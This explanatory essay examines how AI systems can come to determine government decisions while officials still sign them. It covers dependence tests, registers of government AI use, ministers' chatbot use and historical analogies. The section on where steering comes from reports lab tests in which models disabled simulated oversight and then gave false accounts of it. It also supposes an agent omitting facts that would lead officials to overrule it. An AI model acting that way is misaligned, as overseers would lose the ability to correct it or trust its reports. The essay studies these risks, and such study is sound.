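# AI-driven capture of government decisions: meaning, mechanisms and safeguards

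## What does it mean for AI to capture an institution's decisions?

AI-driven decision capture occurs when an AI system, or whoever shapes it, determines an institution's decisions and the institution cannot readily notice, contest or reverse this. Officials keep their posts, sign the decisions and remain the legal decision-makers. The idea applies across government, including welfare offices, police forces, courts, immigration services, armed forces and policymaking. Few researchers use the phrase. They have mostly studied parts of the problem under other names, such as automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking), algorithmic decision-making and loss of control. Nobody appears to have documented the capture of a whole government.

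An official in a benefits office might receive a disability support claim with an eighty-page file. An AI system produces a one-page summary of the file and drafts a letter refusing the claim for lack of medical evidence. The official reads the summary and letter, sees nothing odd and approves the refusal. Legally, the official has refused the claim. But if the system had drafted an award from the same file, the official might well have approved that too. If so, the official's approval did very little to determine the outcome. The official had formal authority, the legal right to make the decision, but not effective control, the practical power to determine what the decision would be.

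The system in such an office could produce risk scores, or it could be a large language model or an AI agent. A risk score is a number that software computes from recorded features of a case to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as an error in a claim. Developers fit the scoring formula to past cases, and the office chooses the cut-off above which a claim goes to an investigator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as a model trained on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise language. Developers then refine the model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, so what it tends to emphasise depends partly on the data and partly on the developers' choices. An AI agent is a system that can use tools and carry out a complex task with little or no human oversight. In the benefits office, it might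 fetch the claimant's records, write to the doctor and enter the refusal in the payment system.

Scores and drafts are usually decision support, meaning that a person still makes the decision. When an agent enters the refusal itself, the decision is automated, meaning that it takes effect without a person judging the case. Capture may also occur with decision support, as the example of the official with the eighty-page file suggests.

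### From influence to capture

An AI system can affect a decision to four different degrees. With *influence*, its output is one consideration among several. The official reads the file, looks at the score and sometimes changes their mind. With *reliance*, the official normally adopts the output with little checking, though the office could still check and does correct itself when appeals or audits turn up mistakes. With *delegation*, the institution deliberately hands over a class of decisions on terms that it has set and can withdraw, as when an office lets software renew every claim whose details have not changed. *Capture* begins when outcomes follow the system's output and the institution can no longer in practice detect, challenge or undo this.

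Offices do not all move through these degrees in order. An office can delegate thousands of renewals a day and remain in control if it checks a sample of the results and can return the work to clerks within a week. Another office can require a human signature on every refusal and still move from reliance to capture without anyone choosing to delegate anything.

The test for capture has two parts, dependence and correction. To measure dependence, hold the facts of the case fixed and vary the system's output. An auditor could take 200 files and give each one to two officials, attaching a draft refusal to one copy and a draft award to the other. The quantity of interest is

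D = P(refusal | same facts, draft refusal) − P(refusal | same facts, draft award)

Suppose the officials refuse 85% of the claims that arrive with a draft refusal, and 20% of the same claims when they arrive with a draft award. Then D is 65 percentage points, and the draft is doing most of the deciding. If the figures were 50% and 46%, the officials would be judging the files largely for themselves. (The numbers are invented.)

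A high D is not enough to show capture, because good advice also produces one. Officials who have learned over the years that a system is nearly always right will follow it even on the auditor's doctored files. The same can happen without AI. Clerks almost always follow a tax table, but no one would say the table has captured the tax office, because a misprint would bring in complaints within days and the office would replace the table.

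So the second part, correction, matters most. The institution needs an independent way to notice that the outputs are wrong or have changed, such as a monthly sample of claims that staff decide without seeing the draft. A claimant or an auditor needs to be able to contest a refusal before someone who does not rely on the same output. The office also needs to be able to reverse course, which is harder once the experienced caseworkers have left. The word "readily" is a matter of degree. Any ministry can in principle switch off the system, but how readily it can do so depends on how well it could process claims afterwards.

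A captured office may make better decisions than it used to, possibly for years, but their quality now depends on something the office does not supervise. If the advice went bad because the supplier shipped a new version or the legislature changed the eligibility rules, an office that had merely been following good advice would find out, while a captured office would keep following it. The objection that nothing is wrong while decisions are better does have some force, at least for the claimants of those years.

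Human officials can be opaque too, since a caseworker may act on intuition and record no reasons. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, acknowledges this but argues that AI differs because it combines three difficulties. First, institutions have long tested people's stated reasons through sworn testimony and cross-examination, but they have no reliable way to confirm that the reasoning a model displays actually produced its output. Second, there can be too many decisions to review individually. Third, trade secrets or contracts may prevent outsiders from examining the model. The argument is persuasive about contesting a decision but less so about noticing a pattern, because an auditor with the 200 files could measure dependence without looking inside the model.

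### Where the steering comes from

When an official no longer controls the outcome, sometimes nobody else does either. A drafting tool may open with the refusal template whenever a field on the form is empty, because a programmer once found that convenient. A score trained on past investigations may reproduce the habits of the investigators who picked those cases. Developers who want correct decisions may train the system on a proxy that is easier to count, such as decisions that no one appealed, which would reward refusing people who are too ill to appeal. Bengio and colleagues use the term goal misspecification for a target that imperfectly matches the intended one. In an experiment they cite, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Training a drafting tool on officials' approvals could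 plausibly have the same effect.

In other cases the steering comes from a person's or company's intention. A supplier might tune a system to cut spending, or an insider might insert hidden code. The intention can also be open. Developers of advanced models write down the behaviour and values a model should follow, in a document that some of them call a constitution, and a government that buys the model gets those values too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this risk "normative capture" and point out that it arises when the model behaves exactly as its developer specified. They add that buyers can often customise a model, so the risk falls mainly on governments without the skill or the mandate to do so. Openness also matters on the government's side. A minister can make policy by publicly setting the cut-off for a risk score, but having it moved so that neither caseworkers nor appeal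 bodies can tell is a way of steering the office through its software.

The remaining possibility is that the AI system has goals of its own, meaning that it selects actions that tend to bring about some result, even when its developers and users intended another. This does not imply that the system is conscious. Bengio and colleagues call such a system misaligned, and they report laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about what they had done. A misaligned agent in a benefits office could in principle omit from its summaries whatever would lead officials to overrule it, though applying these findings to government offices is conjecture.

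The line between an error nobody intended and a goal of the system's own is less clear than these descriptions suggest. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody had intended this, but the agent was competently pursuing something. Bengio and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation and count it, along with misspecified targets, as a form of misalignment. For a system that only produces a risk score, "an error that nobody intended" seems the more sensible description. Talk of a system's own goals becomes useful when the system plans and acts over many steps.

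The test for capture is the same whatever the source, but the remedy depends on the source. New training data may fix a bad proxy, but it will do little if the supplier wants the refusals.

### How this differs from regulatory capture

Since the economist George Stigler's work of 1971, social scientists have used the term "regulatory capture" for cases in which an industry bends the regulator that is supposed to control it. In Stigler's model, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. Later writers also include firms that get rules weakened or left unenforced. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to AI companies in the United States. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. Their definition excludes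 bad policies that arose without industry and industry influence that does the public no harm. They regard some of this harmless influence as desirable because regulators need the technical expertise.

One paper catalogues 15 mechanisms of influence and reports interviews about them with 17 experts on AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic researchers in 10 and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. These counts reflect what experts worry about and are weaker than evidence that any particular policy was distorted.

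Decision capture drops both of Wei and colleagues' requirements. No industry has to be involved, since a careless default can also steer decisions, and the outcome does not have to be bad, only hard to correct. Dropping the second requirement makes capture easier to assess. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the public interest is often ill-defined and that people contest the goals of AI regulation, so a charge of regulatory capture tends to become an argument about which policy was right. Whether an office can still detect and undo what its software does is a narrower question, which an auditor can partly answer. However, the definition also includes some offices that are doing no harm.

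The two conditions can reinforce each other. A company that persuades a ministry to drop the audit requirement for a system it sells has influenced a regulator in the old way, and has also removed a check that could reveal that the system was making the ministry's decisions. The methods can also be similar. Controlling what policymakers read is one of the oldest forms of influence, and a system that condenses eighty pages into one controls what the benefits official reads, whether or not anyone intends it to.

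### Bias, loss of control and the nearest official categories

"AI-driven capture of decisions" is not a well-established term. Contributors to a wiki on AI risk use it, but they apply it to hiring, lending and medicine as well as to government, and they largely equate it with bias. Bias means that a system treats some groups of people systematically worse than others, and it can occur separately from capture. If an office has working audits and appeals, it can discover and stop the injustice of a biased score. A system that treats everyone even-handedly has still captured an office's decisions if no one there can check or overrule it. Capture and bias do make each other worse, because an office that cannot detect patterns in its decisions will also miss discrimination.

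Loss of control also differs from decision capture. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Decision capture does not require recovery to be as difficult, and it includes cases where someone other than the institution is in control, such as a supplier who quietly steers refusals. Bengio and colleagues also treat bias and loss of control separately. They left bias out of the 2026 edition, which concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but kept a full section on loss of control.

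Official lists of AI risks have no entry for the capture of an institution's decisions. The closest is "Human-AI Configuration" in the 2024 generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers over-reliance and automation bias in the people who use a system, but not the effects on their institution. A 2024 list of priority risks from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, and the erosion of accountability by systems that people cannot explain. Each of these could contribute to capture or result from it.

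The closest official term is "passive loss of control", which Bengio and colleagues define as broad adoption of AI undermining human control through over-reliance on AI for decision-making or other important societal functions. The term fits the benefits office that drifted but not the one that a supplier steers. Bengio and colleagues give the idea a footnote and a glossary entry, and devote their section on loss of control to active scenarios, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight.

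Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list seven failure modes, three of which overlap with decision capture. "Unauditable authority" means that citizens and oversight bodies cannot examine how AI-mediated decisions were made, such as the denial of a benefit. "Normative centralization" means that authority over values shifts from elected officials to the developers of the models that governments buy. "Power concentration" means that institutions come to depend less on citizens and more on AI providers. This argument is close to gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them. In their draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish these failures from harms to individuals, such as discrimination, and argue that they do not always require a misaligned model.

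The two documents differ sharply on how real these problems are, although Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-authored the second. According to the safety report, it is "highly speculative" that weakened individual judgement adds up to weakened institutions, and methods for measuring such an effect are lacking. According to the working draft, all seven failure modes are "already visible, to varying degrees" in current deployments. They differ partly because each group counts different things as evidence. Opaque systems and dependence on a few suppliers are easy to find. But for unauditable authority, the draft relies on argument, earlier work about secretive scoring systems and evidence that models' explanations can be unfaithful. It includes no measurement of an agency that lost the ability to correct its own decisions. Whether agencies lose that ability is the question that matters for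 capture, and on it the safety report's more cautious wording has better support.

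## Where do governments already use AI in making decisions?

Governments use AI at every stage of a decision, from sorting incoming cases to acting on them without human approval. The best-documented tools sort, search, summarise or draft, and an official still makes the decision. Public records name thousands of tools but include almost nothing about how often officials follow their output, so the records are more useful for identifying where decision capture could occur than for establishing whether it has.

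### From sorting cases to acting on them

Casework usually begins with sorting. The British tools that Computer Weekly found in the government's published records include one that triages correspondence at the Treasury and a "Complexity Application Routing Solution" for visa applications. Routing may affect who examines an application and for how long, though it does not itself grant or refuse the application. Some tools also score the person concerned. The US Department of Justice lists one called PATTERN, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis of what agencies report about their own AI, notes that PATTERN was previously linked to eligibility for early release.

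Other tools find or summarize evidence. Staff at Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence can use one to search the institute's published guidance. In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs has a tool for "Summarization of Clinical Data", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

The UK Ministry of Defence has an AI writing assistant for drafting. AI has also been used, at least on a trial basis, to help draft laws. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a government pension bill and that its suggestions were astonishing, "even down to specific wording". AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated systems, quotes the speech in its interim study *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* but could not establish which tool he meant.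 His remark does not show that any of the tool's wording became law.

A recommending tool proposes what the outcome should be. The Administration for Children and Families, a US agency that funds social programmes, reported two tools that come close to this. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, they flag grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. A flag amounts to advice to change or stop something. It is unclear how often staff disagree with the flags.

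Tools that act without case-by-case approval are the hardest to document. Veterans Affairs lists one from Forescout called "AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement", but little beyond the name is public. Forescout sells network security software, so the tool presumably blocks suspicious devices rather than ruling on veterans' claims. Governments have also automated decisions about people. Australia's Robodebt scheme did so and generated false debts.

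A tool's place in this sequence does not determine how much it affects outcomes. A routing tool that sends weak-looking applications to a queue for five-minute reviews could affect more outcomes than a writing assistant that polishes letters after the official has decided.

### What the official counts show

Every year, US federal agencies outside defence and intelligence must report their AI uses to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, and agencies classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial reconstruction from OMB's data file, has the same two totals. It also shows that many entries are not yet working systems:

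| Stage reported | Entries |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| No stage in the published counts | 338 |

Agencies reported fewer than a third of the entries as deployed systems. Growth is also hard to measure. Brookings puts the increase over 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive puts it at 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 total. Some of the increase comes from changes in how agencies report. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting, not its use of AI. Brookings found that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages as AI uses.

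Veterans Affairs (215), the Justice Department (114) and Homeland Security (55) account for 86% of the high-impact entries. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most AI uses of any agency, 447, but classed only two as high-impact.

A narrower definition may be part of the explanation. Under the Biden administration, the stricter category covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 175 of those in the old category kept an equivalent label, while 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

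Agencies also apply the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the high-impact label whenever an output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept it for tools whose output was not the sole basis. Two offices in the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same PATTERN tool, but only one labeled it high-impact. Another 110 entries across government are for uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

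Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, and that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. An agency could approve nearly every AI-drafted refusal and still say in good faith that the principal basis for each was the claimant's file. The count of 445 therefore reflects how agencies interpreted a narrow test, and it may omit systems that determine a large share of outcomes.

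The inventory is even weaker on correction, the other half of the test for capture. Only 16 of the 445 high-impact entries report an established process for appealing the system's outcome. Another 78 report one in progress, 34 are marked not applicable and 317 have no answer. These figures overstate the problem, because OMB asks the question only about fully deployed systems and a blank doesn't show that there is no appeal process. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This is good evidence of poor reporting, but some agencies may have safeguards that they did not describe.

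Britain has a national standard under which public bodies publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public, according to *Government Departments*, a technology minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2026). There were 59 records in May 2025 (Data in government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) and 125 by April 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*). *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an unofficial and undated count by Tesseract Academy, found 136 records from 73 bodies.

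The Government Digital Service, which is responsible for the standard, claims in *Working in the open* that departments' records now give "a full picture" of data and algorithms in central government services. This claim is too strong because the exercise covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and left out arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that deliver many services. In a second answer, in late February 2026, Murray acknowledged that no single mandatory mechanism counts every tool in operation.

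Procurement figures suggest a larger market. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026) cites a reported total of more than 1,500 British public-sector AI contracts worth £3.35 billion. The difference between the number of contracts and the number of tools doesn't show how many tools are missing, because contracts and tools are different units and many contracts may have nothing to do with decisions about people.

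Smaller registers have similar gaps. New York State's inventory lists 19 programs from 13 agencies and leaves out tools that agencies use only internally. The state's technology director, Dru Rai, told a budget hearing that the list was probably "smaller than it should be" (Route Fifty, *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use*, 2026). *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) describes research that found many Australian federal agencies do not properly meet their reporting obligations.

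### Ministers and their chatbots

Inventories cover tools that agencies build or buy. The public learns what ministers ask chatbots only through interviews and freedom of information requests, if at all.

The best-known case is that of Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary at the time. The magazine *New Scientist* asked for his ChatGPT history in January 2025. His department, DSIT, withheld the full export in its reply, *FOI2025-00038* (2025). A month later, it granted a narrower request for prompts and responses from his work as secretary of state (DSIT, *FOI2025-00120*, 2025). City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reported that Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant, and why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI.

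That last question is the closest to policy, since a minister's view of why firms hold back could affect what he offers them. But the released questions and answers do not show what Kyle did afterwards, whom else he consulted or whether he believed the reply. They establish that a minister used a chatbot for his work, but not that it changed a decision.

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has described much heavier use, telling the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He said he gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks it for a structure and two or three more ideas, then thinks about the result and tries again, usually for four or five rounds. Yet when AlgorithmWatch requested the prompts he had written in his official capacity, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots as minister.

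Both statements could be true if the ministry treats this as private thinking, perhaps on a private account. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a digital minister who spends an hour organising his ideas is probably working on digital policy for some of it. AlgorithmWatch makes much the same point. Wildberger's account suggests active use, with him judging and revising each answer, and he attributes no decision in it to a chatbot. The bigger concern is that a chatbot may influence his thinking without his noticing, because in AlgorithmWatch's small tests, changing who was asking could reverse a model's assessment of the evidence.

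The AI tools used by British civil servants have changed quickly. Redbox, an in-house chatbot built on outside companies' language models, helped them to research topics and summarise documents. In the summer of 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, who sent about 30,000 messages a week, or roughly five each. These counts do not show which messages led to advice or whether anyone acted on it. By October the government was winding Redbox down, partly because Microsoft had made Copilot Chat freely available to many departments. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini and that the Ministry of Justice had arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 staff.

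Eric Ueland, deputy director for management at the US Office of Management and Budget, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the major agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. This figure measures access, and far fewer employees could be using a chatbot to make decisions.

### An AI minister, deregulation and the tariff formula

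Some of the most prominent examples rest on announcements. Albania's government presented its "AI minister", Diella, as a system for handling public procurement, the process by which the state chooses its suppliers. Awarding contracts would be a substantial power, but AlgorithmWatch gives no example of a tender that Diella has decided. The title of minister is not evidence of effective control, because it could be given either to a system that picks the winners or to an assistant that helps officials fill in tender documents.

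American plans to use AI in regulation have so far focused on removing rules. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" intended to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, a critical essay from September 2025, describes this plan and similar proposals in Ohio, Virginia and Congress, but does not identify a rule that the tool has removed. It argues that the people behind such tools supply the agenda. That seems right about the overall direction, since elected leaders can openly choose to deregulate, but it is less clear who would choose the individual rules. If officials approved 100,000 deletions that they had no time to read, the tool would determine most of those choices.

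Writing new regulations with AI would be a further step. Ueland has suggested using AI to examine executive orders, memos and other policy documents to keep agencies' work in line with the president's intentions. This proposal is for checking policy and is not evidence that a model has written a regulation that took effect.

AlgorithmWatch thinks it likely that the Trump administration used an answer from chatbots to set the tariffs it presented in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the published rates, then found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the example "admittedly unprovable".

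The resemblance is evidence that officials used a chatbot, but its strength depends on how likely they were to reach the same formula on their own. The chatbots warned that the formula was extremely simplistic, so a person in a hurry might also have devised it. Officials and chatbots could also have drawn on the same published ideas. The observers already knew the formula when they questioned the chatbots, which may have influenced how they worded their prompts. Their tests show that a chatbot could have supplied the formula, but establishing that one did would require a log of the prompts, an early draft or testimony from an official involved.

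Even if that were proven, the tariffs would be an example of careless reliance, not capture. Outsiders quickly reconstructed the method and criticised it in public, and nothing suggests that the administration was unable to replace it.

### Why the records undercount influence

The inventories overstate the number of working systems, but they probably understate how much AI influences decisions. One reason is that they describe the most ordinary uses in the least detail. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to report 20 common kinds of use collectively. These include writing first drafts of documents and briefings, summarising long reports, prioritising incoming email and selecting news articles. A department where thousands of employees use AI for these tasks every day can cover each with a single entry. The US Department of Energy's inventory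 page, for instance, gives estimated licence counts for such categories.

Agencies must still report a drafting or summarising tool individually if it is high-impact, but that again depends on the principal-basis test. Suppose a benefits office used a general-purpose chatbot to summarise medical files. If the office regarded its officials' judgement as the principal basis for each decision, it could report the chatbot only in the collective entry for summaries, even if its refusals closely followed what the chatbot wrote. An agency that used AI to write the first draft of a regulation could likewise report that use only collectively.

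Whole areas are also missing from the inventory. OMB's rules exempt the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national security systems elsewhere in government. Brookings adds that the inventory does not account for AI that DOGE deployed. Public counts are therefore of little use for understanding how AI is used in defence, where a mistaken decision can be impossible to reverse.

Even with full compliance, nobody could use the inventory to estimate how much a decision depends on an AI system, because the forms do not collect the necessary data. Agencies describe a system's purpose, expected benefits, outputs and supplier, and for deployed high-impact systems they add information about testing, monitoring and appeals. The forms have no fields for how often officials override the output, how long they spend checking it or how outcomes changed after the agency began using the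 system.

Much government use of AI leaves no record. AlgorithmWatch cites research by Tangi and colleagues, who concluded that public employees' "autonomous and often undocumented use" of generative AI is already widespread. An official who pastes a policy paper into a chatbot and copies three points from its answer into a briefing may leave nothing for an auditor to find, and the minister who reads the briefing may not know that a chatbot selected those points.

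Freedom of information requests have filled little of this gap. After the Kyle release, the British government rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious", a legal ground for refusing burdensome or improper requests. Germany's research ministry gave AlgorithmWatch much the same answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, as the digital ministry had given about Wildberger. The Chancellery's reply was overdue when the group published. A ministry may hold no records, so these responses are not evidence that ministers are hiding heavy use, but they leave researchers with very little to study. AlgorithmWatch counted seven questions in the list that Kyle's department released, and it found no comparable release in Germany or Switzerland.

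## How can control shift when an official still signs the decision?

Control can move away from an official gradually, with no change in the law and no plan to replace anyone. An AI system selects what the official sees and drafts the answer, and it may also supply the figures managers use to judge the work. Departing from the draft then becomes harder for the official than agreeing with it. Over time, staff may lose the skill to decide without the system, and the office may drop the procedures that allowed them to do so.

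Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, explains this shift in control as a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a minister, hands work to an agent who knows more about it. Because monitoring takes time, the agent can shape the outcome without disobeying anyone, even though the principal can still overrule. Niu calls formal authority *auctoritas* and effective control *potestas*, and argues that *potestas* drifts towards whoever selects the evidence and writes the drafts.

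In the usual version of this theory, the agent has interests of its own. Most government software has none, so any divergence from what officials want must come from a bad proxy, a careless default or a person behind the system. Monitoring takes time and effort in either case, and Niu argues that rulers willingly rely on agents they can't fully monitor because they have more matters to decide than they can read about. Three episodes from imperial China illustrate how this can happen.

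### Selecting the evidence and drafting the answer

After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could manage, so they gave the job to palace eunuchs, the Commissioners for Privy Affairs. The eunuchs began as messengers, but in time they could move some reports forward and hold others back. Niu gives the example of a famine report that reaches the emperor only after he has approved a military campaign. Nobody has falsified anything, but he made the decision without taking the famine into account.

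Software that answers questions about a large file can have a similar effect. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program cuts the file into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that roughly represents its meaning. It converts the official's question in the same way, then ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match those of the question. A common measure is

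similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q is the question's list and d is the passage's. Only the top few passages go to the language model, which writes its answer from them. If an eighty-page benefits file yields 160 passages and the model receives ten, it works from about 6% of the file. A neighbour's note about how often the claimant falls could decide the case, yet rank eleventh because it uses none of the vocabulary in the question. The official reads a fluent summary and has no reason to suspect that the note exists.

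A clerk who prepares a file also leaves things out, but the official can ask the clerk what they left out. The official can make a similar check on retrieval software if it logs the passages it dropped. The loss of control therefore depends on how the office sets up the software.

In Niu's example from Ming China, the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep executive power for himself, which left the throne with more documents than one person could handle. Secretaries took over the reading and drafted a reply to each document on an attached slip. Only the emperor could approve or rewrite the reply, which he did in red ink. Niu quotes the official Ming history: "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

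Niu infers that the secretaries were governing, but the quotation doesn't establish this. Secretaries who knew what the emperor wanted could have written their drafts to match, and he would have approved nearly all of those too. Similarly, when an office approves 98% of its AI drafts, the approval rate doesn't show whether the officials or the AI are determining the decisions. A test like the one with the 200 benefits files could resolve this.

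The Ming case is more useful for showing how effort can favour approval. Approving a draft reply took a stroke of the brush, whereas rejecting it meant going back to the documents and composing another. Niu sees the same imbalance in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The brief looked professional, and checking it meant searching a legal database for every citation. But the other side in a lawsuit has a reason to check, and the lawyer was caught and punished. A claimant who receives an AI-drafted refusal may have no lawyer and may never see the summary behind it.

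Managers can add to the pressure by what they measure. If a dashboard shows cases closed per day and how often decisions match the system's recommendation, officials who read whole files will look slow and those who override the system will look unreliable. What the system is designed to predict can also be misleading. Niu cites research by Obermeyer and colleagues on a widely used health-risk algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their medical needs. It gave sicker Black patients too low a priority. Checking how well the algorithm predicted costs could have missed this problem, which stayed largely invisible until outside researchers audited it.

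### When checking stops paying

Niu calls the central difficulty the verification gap, the difference between what an official approves and what the official has the resources to check. The gap can widen when an AI system improves.

Imagine that a check costs an office 15 in staff time and an uncaught error costs it 500 in appeals and repayments. If a check catches every error and a share p of the drafts are wrong, checking pays when

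p × 500 > 15, or p > 3%

An office that replaces a system with a 10% error rate by one with a 2% error rate will therefore stop checking:

| | Worse system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Average loss that a check prevents | 50 | 10 |
| Do officials check? | Yes | No |
| Errors that get through per 1,000 cases | 0 | 20 |
| Total cost to the office per 1,000 cases | 15,000 | 10,000 |

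The better system saves the office 5,000 but lets through 20 wrong decisions, while the worse one lets through none. On these figures each check would cost more than it saved, so officials who skip the checks aren't being lazy. At the threshold, a fall in the error rate from 3.1% to 2.9% raises uncaught errors from 0 to 29 per 1,000 decisions. A real office would change less suddenly, because officials know the error rate only roughly and their checks miss some errors.

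The table includes only the office's losses from errors. If each wrongly refused claimant loses a further 1,500, the full loss per error is 2,000, and a check is worth 40 on average even at a 2% error rate. If all 20 errors are wrong refusals, the office saves 5,000 by not checking, while claimants lose 30,000.

The direction of the errors also matters. If the system makes ten wrong refusals and ten wrong awards in every 1,000 claims, the office still refuses about the right number. If all 20 errors are refusals, the system has in effect tightened the rules, and in 100,000 cases it produces 2,000 refusals that the law did not require. The errors may also fall on a small group. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 claimants have handwritten medical records that the system reads badly, and all 20 errors fall on them. Their error rate is then 40%. Checking one of their files would save the office an average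 loss of 200, but officials who know only the overall rate will leave those files unchecked too. A supplier or insider who wanted more refusals could add them without making checks worthwhile, as long as the overall error rate stayed below 3%.

Another problem is that the office learned the 2% error rate while someone was still checking. If the legislature changes the eligibility rules and the rate rises to 10%, officials should start checking again, but they would not see the increase in their daily work. They would let through 100 errors per 1,000 cases, at a cost to the office of 50,000, until appeals or an outside audit alerted them. If neither did, their reliance on the AI would have become capture.

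### What it costs to disagree

In Niu's Qin episode, an intermediary punishes people who contradict him. Zhao Gao, the chancellor, wanted to seize power but was unsure of the court. He presented a deer to the Second Emperor, called it a horse and watched how the officials answered. Later he secretly prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. The test deceived nobody, because everyone could see the animal, but it taught the court that people who told the truth would be punished.

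Niu compares this to the way developers train language models on human approval, which can reward agreeable answers over correct ones (sycophancy). The comparison is loose because the pressure on the model comes from the people it is supposed to serve, not from a rival of theirs. The episode is a closer match for the officials who use the model, who have reason to avoid disagreeing with it even without a chancellor to fear. Niu points out that an official who overrides a system and turns out to be wrong takes the full blame, while one who followed it can blame the technology.

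In an invented example, an official faces 10 units of blame for mistakenly overriding the draft and 2 for mistakenly following it. If the official is 60% sure that the draft is wrong, the expected blame is 4 units for overriding it (0.4 × 10) and 1.2 for accepting it (0.6 × 2). Overriding carries less expected blame only when the official is more than 83% sure. If a manager punished mistaken approvals as severely as mistaken overrides, that threshold would fall to 50%. Some officials will override even when accepting the draft would carry less expected blame, and measuring how often would take experiments and case data.

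The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool, or IPIC, may be a small real example of this shift. It applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends people for enforcement steps, such as preparing their removal from the country. The British campaign group Privacy International reported in its article *Automating the hostile environment* that caseworkers had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one.

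According to Privacy International's later complaint to the data protection regulator, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), caseworkers who reject a recommendation pick a reason from a drop-down menu and can add a comment, while those who accept one give no reason. For removals, caseworkers have 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 to change a rejection. They also have to update other Home Office systems after rejecting a recommendation.

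These details come from Home Office training guides, some dated 2023, that the department released in redacted form. The guides are good evidence that the rule existed, but they don't show how often caseworkers accept recommendations. In an earlier dispute over the same documents, the Home Office said that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, according to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). The ICO accepted this account, but it was ruling on whether the department could withhold information and did not consider whether the rule on explanations discourages rejections.

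The Home Office also said that staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in the main casework system to carry it out. This weakens Privacy International's argument that officials will rubber-stamp recommendations because it is "so much easier". Rejecting a recommendation takes a few clicks and an update, while accepting one may lead to more work later. Without timings or acceptance rates, it is hard to tell which option a busy caseworker would prefer.

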